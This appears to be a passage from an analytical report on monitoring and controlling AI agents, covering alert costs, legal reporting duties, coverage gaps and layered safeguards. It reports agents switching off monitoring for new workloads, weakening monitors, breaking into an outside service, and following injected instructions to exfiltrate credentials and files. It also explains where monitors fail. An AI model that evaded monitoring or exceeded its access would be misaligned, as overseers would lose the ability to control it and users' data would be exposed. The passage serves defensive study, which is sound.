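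p × D > (1 − p) × C

If 2% of alerts are real, as in the earlier example, a halt is worthwhile only if the damage it would avoid is at least 49 times the cost of a wrong halt. A wrong refusal that costs 10 cents in computing time is worth risking to prevent $5 of damage. A pause that costs $200 in staff time must prevent about $9,800, and a halt across a research cluster that costs $1 million must prevent $49 million. If further review raises the share of real alerts to 27%, the multiple falls from 49 to 2.7. This is a good reason to refuse the action immediately and gather more evidence before a more disruptive step, unless the possible damage is severe.

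OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident gives some idea of how expensive the largest halts are. The company stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then had to decide case by case which work could resume. By August 18, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and a significant number of jobs were still waiting. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". These halts followed a real incident, but a false alarm that led to the same response would be as expensive and cause the same delays.

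Halting an agent can cause damage if it leaves a change half finished. If the deployment agent is stopped after it has switched off the old server but before it has started the new one, the service goes down. Engineers can reduce this risk by dividing work into steps that either complete or have no effect, and letting a monitor pause the agent between them. For a severe alert, they may still accept an outage rather than leave the agent with access for another minute.

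False alarms also teach people to dismiss alerts. If 49 out of 50 are false, an employee who dismisses every alert without reading it is right 98% of the time. OpenAI's 30-minute rule counters this habit only if staff need evidence to call an alert false. A company could test for the habit by planting realistic alerts and counting how many its staff dismiss, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands in permission prompts.

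The halt needs testing too, because the automatic stop failed on September 20. Testing it during ordinary work interrupts some runs, but that is much less harmful than discovering a fault during an incident.

### Legal duties to monitor and report

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires providers (the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name) to design these systems so that people can monitor them, override their output and stop them "in a safe state". Stopping an agent halfway through a change of servers would not leave it in a safe state.

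Article 26 binds deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system in their work. They must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, monitor the system in use and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse information about how their systems perform after sale.

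Most of these duties have not started. Leaseurope, a leasing trade body, says the high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, as amended, the requirements in Articles 14 and 26 apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment. For high-risk systems built into products, Leaseurope gives the date as August 2, 2028. The deployment agent would probably not count as high-risk in either category, so its owner would not have these duties even then.

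California and New York regulate the developers of the most powerful models, regardless of how customers use those models. California's law, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, explains that New York's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

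New York's incident reports will go to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Davis Polk. IRMI says a report must give the date, briefly describe the incident, explain why it qualifies, and state whether it involved internal use of a model. The last item matters because the Hugging Face incident and the September 20 case both arose in a developer's own research.

The threshold for reporting is high. California's definition covers deaths or injuries from loss of control over a model or from theft of its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that misused a billing key would fall well below this threshold. A company that only uses another developer's model has no duty to report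 under either state's law, but if its agent exposed customers' records, data-protection law and its own contracts might still require it to tell those customers.

US lawmakers have also proposed rules for shutting down AI systems. Stan describes one bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, and another that would leave the decision to companies. In September 2026 California's governor ordered officials to advance a shutdown mechanism for frontier models and to check regularly that it works. Experts doubt that a single switch would be enough, because large models run in many data centres, some of which the developer may not control.

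## What monitoring cannot secure by itself

A monitor's error rates describe only the actions that reach it. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its agents' harmful actions and the monitor misses 17% of those. About 25% of all harmful actions then go unnoticed, because 10% never reach the monitor and it misses another 15%. Halving the miss rate would reduce the total to 18%, while extending the unchanged monitor to every action would reduce it to 17%.

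### Activity that no monitor covers

OpenAI already monitored most internal use of coding agents when its test agents broke into Hugging Face, but it did not monitor those tests. Gaps can also open while an agent works. Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that OpenAI has found several cases in which an agent launched a new workload with monitoring turned off. OpenAI was still monitoring the agent, but not the new workload.

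The deployment agent could create such a gap by accident. Suppose it sets up a nightly job that restarts failed deployments, and the job logs in with the billing key. The harness records the agent creating the job but not what the job does later, because the run is over by then.

A company's list of things to monitor will always be out of date, since agents keep creating new ones. It is safer to refuse to run anything that has no monitor. OpenAI plans to require a documented argument that monitoring is adequate for every category of workload, and to terminate workloads that don't meet this requirement. OpenAI's Control Room could help enforce this for workloads that run a model, but the nightly job doesn't, so it would need a separate check.

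Isolating an agent can also make it harder to monitor. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the user's real one. This isolation also keeps out the security software that companies install on employees' computers to detect attacks. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

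### Harm that looks like ordinary work

Full coverage does not help if a harmful action looks the same as a proper one. In its response to NIST, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on AI risks, compares a misaligned agent to a malicious employee. The agent's access is authorised, and unlike an employee, it has no social life in which colleagues might notice a change. It can collect data and credentials through steps that are each permitted. The institute describes what a capable agent could do in principle, but Anthropic has found simpler versions of the problem in its own products.

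In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a task that included sending credentials to an outsider. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. A monitor that checks actions against what the user authorised has no basis for flagging this, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic notes that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same, and concludes that only limits on file and network access are reliable in such a case.

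In the other case, which Anthropic learned of from an outside report, an attacker could get Cowork to send out a user's files through a destination that Anthropic had approved. The sandbox worked as designed, but the data still left. Anthropic has since tightened the check and now treats approving a destination as permission to use everything available there. It also warns that once planted text has misdirected an agent, the log may contain only a successful, authorised request. A monitor reviewing that log would find nothing wrong, so there is good reason to inspect material before the agent reads it.

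Operators can also give an agent more power than they intend. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) explains the incident in AISI's tests this way. A monitor can check an action against an agent's authority only if someone has stated what that authority is.

### Context the monitor lacks

In other cases the evidence exists but does not reach the monitor. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested how one extra piece of information changed a monitor's judgments. A DeepSeek model judged 87 harmful and 58 harmless actions, mostly on cloud systems and databases. When it was given only the action, it let 5 harmful ones through and flagged 13 harmless ones. When Yang added a short description written by a person, it let no harmful ones through and flagged 5 harmless ones.

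The descriptions often named the threat, which is more help than a real monitor would get. But the result indicates that some errors come from missing information, and a more capable judge with the same information might still make them.

A monitor's position determines what information it can use. After the Cowork case, Anthropic put the new check inside the virtual machine because its servers could not tell Cowork requests from other customers' requests. Some facts are unavailable to a monitor in any position. For example, if the finance department approves the use of the billing key over the phone, no monitor can confirm the approval. The company can avoid this by recording approvals in the system that issues credentials, where the monitor can look them up.

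### Errors that the agent and its monitor share

A monitor with all the relevant information may still repeat the agent's mistake. If the deployment agent reads "get this working today, whatever it takes" as permission to use the billing key, a monitor running the same model may well read it the same way. In one real case, Claude Code and its classifier both took "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared history.

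Engineers met this problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately to the same specification would fail on different inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts. Nogueira and colleagues later found the same pattern in programs written by twelve language models. A majority vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement it would have given with independent errors. The paper also cites research finding that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models that resemble it.

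*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports an experiment with 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another and a program scored both by fixed rules. The experiment varied how similar the two agents were. When they were copies of the same small Mistral model, both failed in 90% of the tasks where at least one did.

Suppose each copy fails in 10% of tasks. If their errors were independent, both would fail in 1%. With a 90% overlap, both fail in about 9.5%, so the second copy succeeds in only about 5% of the tasks where the first fails. Some of this overlap may come from the handover, since the second agent works with what the first passes on. But using a different model for one of the agents significantly reduced the association between their failures, so sharing a model explains at least part of it. Choosing that model from another company did not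 reduce the association significantly further.

Extra copies of a monitor do little to help. If N monitors have equally large errors with correlation r between them, and σ² is the variance of one monitor's error, the error of their average score has variance

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N)

If r is 0.5, using a hundred monitors still leaves just over half the variance of using one. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI monitors built on a shared model and concludes that only monitors that use different kinds of evidence can get below the limit. In the deployment example, a server log entry showing a login by the billing service is such evidence, because it exists regardless of how any model interprets the user's request.

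### Monitors that the agent's own work can affect

According to Zorz, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened monitoring during routine coding tasks. The company does not yet know whether the models failed to understand why monitoring matters or have a tendency to evade it. It plans experiments to find out, and the answer will affect how it trains later models.

A monitor is software, so an agent that maintains a company's software may be able to change the monitor. Even if the agent does not want to avoid oversight, such access would break the old requirement that programs cannot tamper with the reference monitor that oversees them.

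OpenAI now instructs auto-review to block attempts to disable monitoring. This should help, but auto-review is a model that sometimes makes mistakes, and some changes to monitoring are legitimate. Permissions give firmer protection. The company can keep the monitor and its settings under an account that no agent can use, and have a person approve any change. It can also send the monitor a harmless test event every few minutes and treat a missing alert as an incident.

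### What permissions, isolation and training add

Each of the other safeguards acts at a different point in the deployment example:

| Safeguard | Effect on the deployment agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | It cannot read the billing key | It misuses the server access that its job requires |
| Isolation | It has the key but cannot connect to the billing servers | It damages something it can connect to |
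| Training | It usually asks for the right credential | In an occasional run it uses the key anyway |
| Monitoring | A check blocks the login, or an alert brings in staff | The login looks normal, or no monitor covers it |

Least privilege prevents an agent from taking actions outside its permissions, whether it is mistaken, overeager or under an attacker's control. As Anthropic puts it, credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it. Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine and gives the machine a token with narrow access for one session. The token can be cancelled without affecting the user's own access. Cowork can also open a folder as read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them.

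Restricting an agent's permissions is difficult because someone has to know beforehand what a task needs. An agent that was denied the key to the billing service will need it if the next task is to repair that service. Companies also tend to leave permissions too broad, because a missing permission stops work immediately, while an unnecessary one usually causes no trouble for years.

Isolation limits what a harmful action can affect. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder, but blocks the network by default. Anthropic found that this reduced permission prompts by 84%. Sandboxing can also reduce false alarms by leaving fewer actions to check. If the classifier in the earlier example had 84% fewer actions to check, false alerts would fall from 4,000 to about 640 per million actions the agent takes.

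A sandbox can have flaws. Anthropic reports that widely used isolation software held up across its products and that the failures were in components it had built itself.

Training makes an agent less likely to try to misuse its access. This matters most for access that the company cannot take away, such as the deployment agent's ability to change the servers it maintains.

### The arithmetic of layers

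Suppose that, despite training, 1 run in 10,000 goes wrong, and that the monitor misses 17% of such runs. Then 1.7 runs in 100,000 go wrong unnoticed. The general formula is

P(wrong and unnoticed) = P(wrong) × P(missed, given that the run went wrong)

The second factor is easy to get wrong because Anthropic measured its 17% miss rate on overeager actions that somebody had noticed. Training may remove mostly the obvious failures and leave those in which using the billing key looks sensible, which are also harder for a monitor to catch. If the monitor misses 60% of the failures that training did not prevent, a million runs will include 60 unnoticed failures instead of 17.

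Yang tested whether the errors of two monitors multiply in this way. The test used 560 harmful actions, a set of 174 text-matching rules and several language models as judges. These are typical results:

| Pair of monitors | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

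To compare pairs, Yang calculates how many independent layers would give the same result:

n = ln(P_joint) / ln(g)

Here P_joint is the share of harmful actions that both monitors miss, and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. For the two judges, n is about 1.3, so the second judge adds roughly a third of what an independent layer would. For the rules and the judge, n is about 2.1. Misses overlapped about as much between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company.

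Yang says the experiment did not establish that rules and a model judge make independent errors. Only seven harmful actions got past both, so the true rate at which both miss could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. On another research team's collection of risky commands, where every monitor missed most cases, the rules' and judges' errors were about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Independent errors can also be frequent. The rules missed 52.9% of the 87 harmful actions from a field they were not written for.

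No attacker adapted to the monitors in Yang's test. Good results on standard tests can overstate performance against a determined adversary. For example, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt but 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts.

Without evidence about how two layers fail together, a company can assume only that their joint miss rate is no higher than the lower of their separate rates. For the rules and the judge, that upper limit is 10.5%, eight times the measured joint rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues show how measuring joint failures can narrow the range of possible rates. For one four-stage system, more of these measurements raised the reliability they could guarantee from about 25% to 41%, with no change to the system itself.

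Improving one layer of defense may not reduce the number of harmful actions that all the layers miss together. Yang added rules for cloud systems, which reduced the rules' miss rate by a fifth, but the added rules caught no harmful action that any group of three judges had missed. A company should therefore test all its layers on the same cases and count the harmful actions that every layer misses.

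A judge's miss rate also depends on whether the company counts referring a case to a person as catching it. One judge missed 1.4% of harmful actions when referrals counted and 9.8% when they did not. The lower figure is appropriate only where somebody is available to deal with the referrals.

Permissions, isolation and monitoring can fail together. If the same administrator account controls the sandbox and the monitor, an agent that gains access to that account can disable both, however reliable each was in separate tests. Engineers can look for such dependencies by switching off one layer in a test and checking that the others still work.

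OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those required in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes the same rigour hard to achieve. A company with one deployment agent has a much easier task, since it can list and test the agent's accounts and connections.

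### Privacy and the surveillance of users' work

A record of what an agent does also shows what its user does, including the user's requests and corrections. It often contains other people's emails or customer records that the agent read, and those people may not know that an agent was involved.

Such records reveal work habits even without the content. Anthropic found in anonymised usage data that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more. Anthropic used this to improve its safeguards. An employer with the same data under employees' names could use it to judge their performance. Employees who expect that may move their work to tools the company does not monitor, which would create another gap in coverage.

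False alarms also intrude on privacy. In the earlier example of a million actions, a person who reviewed all 4,083 alerts would read about 4,000 pieces of harmless work to find 83 harmful actions. A second automated stage reduces this intrusion as well as the workload.

A company can limit what it collects. The log can identify the key an agent used by storing its hash, which avoids creating another copy of the secret. Reviewers can work without names or message contents until an alert justifies opening them. Deleting records early protects privacy but makes some investigations impossible. OpenAI traced its agents' first use of the shared service back about three months, which it could not have done if it had deleted those records after 30 days.

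Least privilege and network restrictions raise fewer of these concerns. A rule that keeps the deployment agent away from the billing servers does not require anyone to read the user's messages.

### Which safeguard should come first

Many security specialists, including a threat researcher published in Infosecurity Magazine, would start by controlling access. Anthropic also advises designing containment first and steering the model's behaviour second, partly because of what it learned from the Claude Code and Cowork cases. For irreversible harm that spreads between firms, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* similarly recommends using defensive AI to remove dangerous options in advance instead of detecting and responding to their use.

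Verma, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology in December 2026, objects that nobody can contain or control what they cannot see. OpenAI's failed repair in July supports this, because with better detection the company could have learned much sooner that its agents were back online.

These positions are compatible if isolation comes first and monitoring checks that it holds. The disagreement over training is harder to settle. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, report that AI safety researchers mostly see the recent incidents as a crisis for alignment, while security practitioners blame a lack of basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that investing more in control, which includes isolation and monitoring, will probably achieve more than investing more in alignment. Their main evidence is that known control methods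 would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

That argument is strong for the present, because companies can adopt existing methods quickly, but it is a weaker guide to spending after they have taken the easy steps. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem that needs research, and they admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Taylor and colleagues warn that several properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening. If that continues, control will depend more on isolation and on how developers train their models.

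Developers combine the safeguards and change which ones they emphasise as a model moves towards release. OpenAI relies on sandboxes during research. When its staff begin to use a model, it tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely, and for public release it adds protection against large-scale misuse. After its own incident, AISI monitored its tests and restricted internet access, and it also reconsidered how it designs the tests.

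A company that only uses agents cannot retrain the model behind its deployment agent, but it can choose one that misuses credentials less often. It can also remove the billing key from the configuration file today, without waiting for the debate about alignment to be settled.
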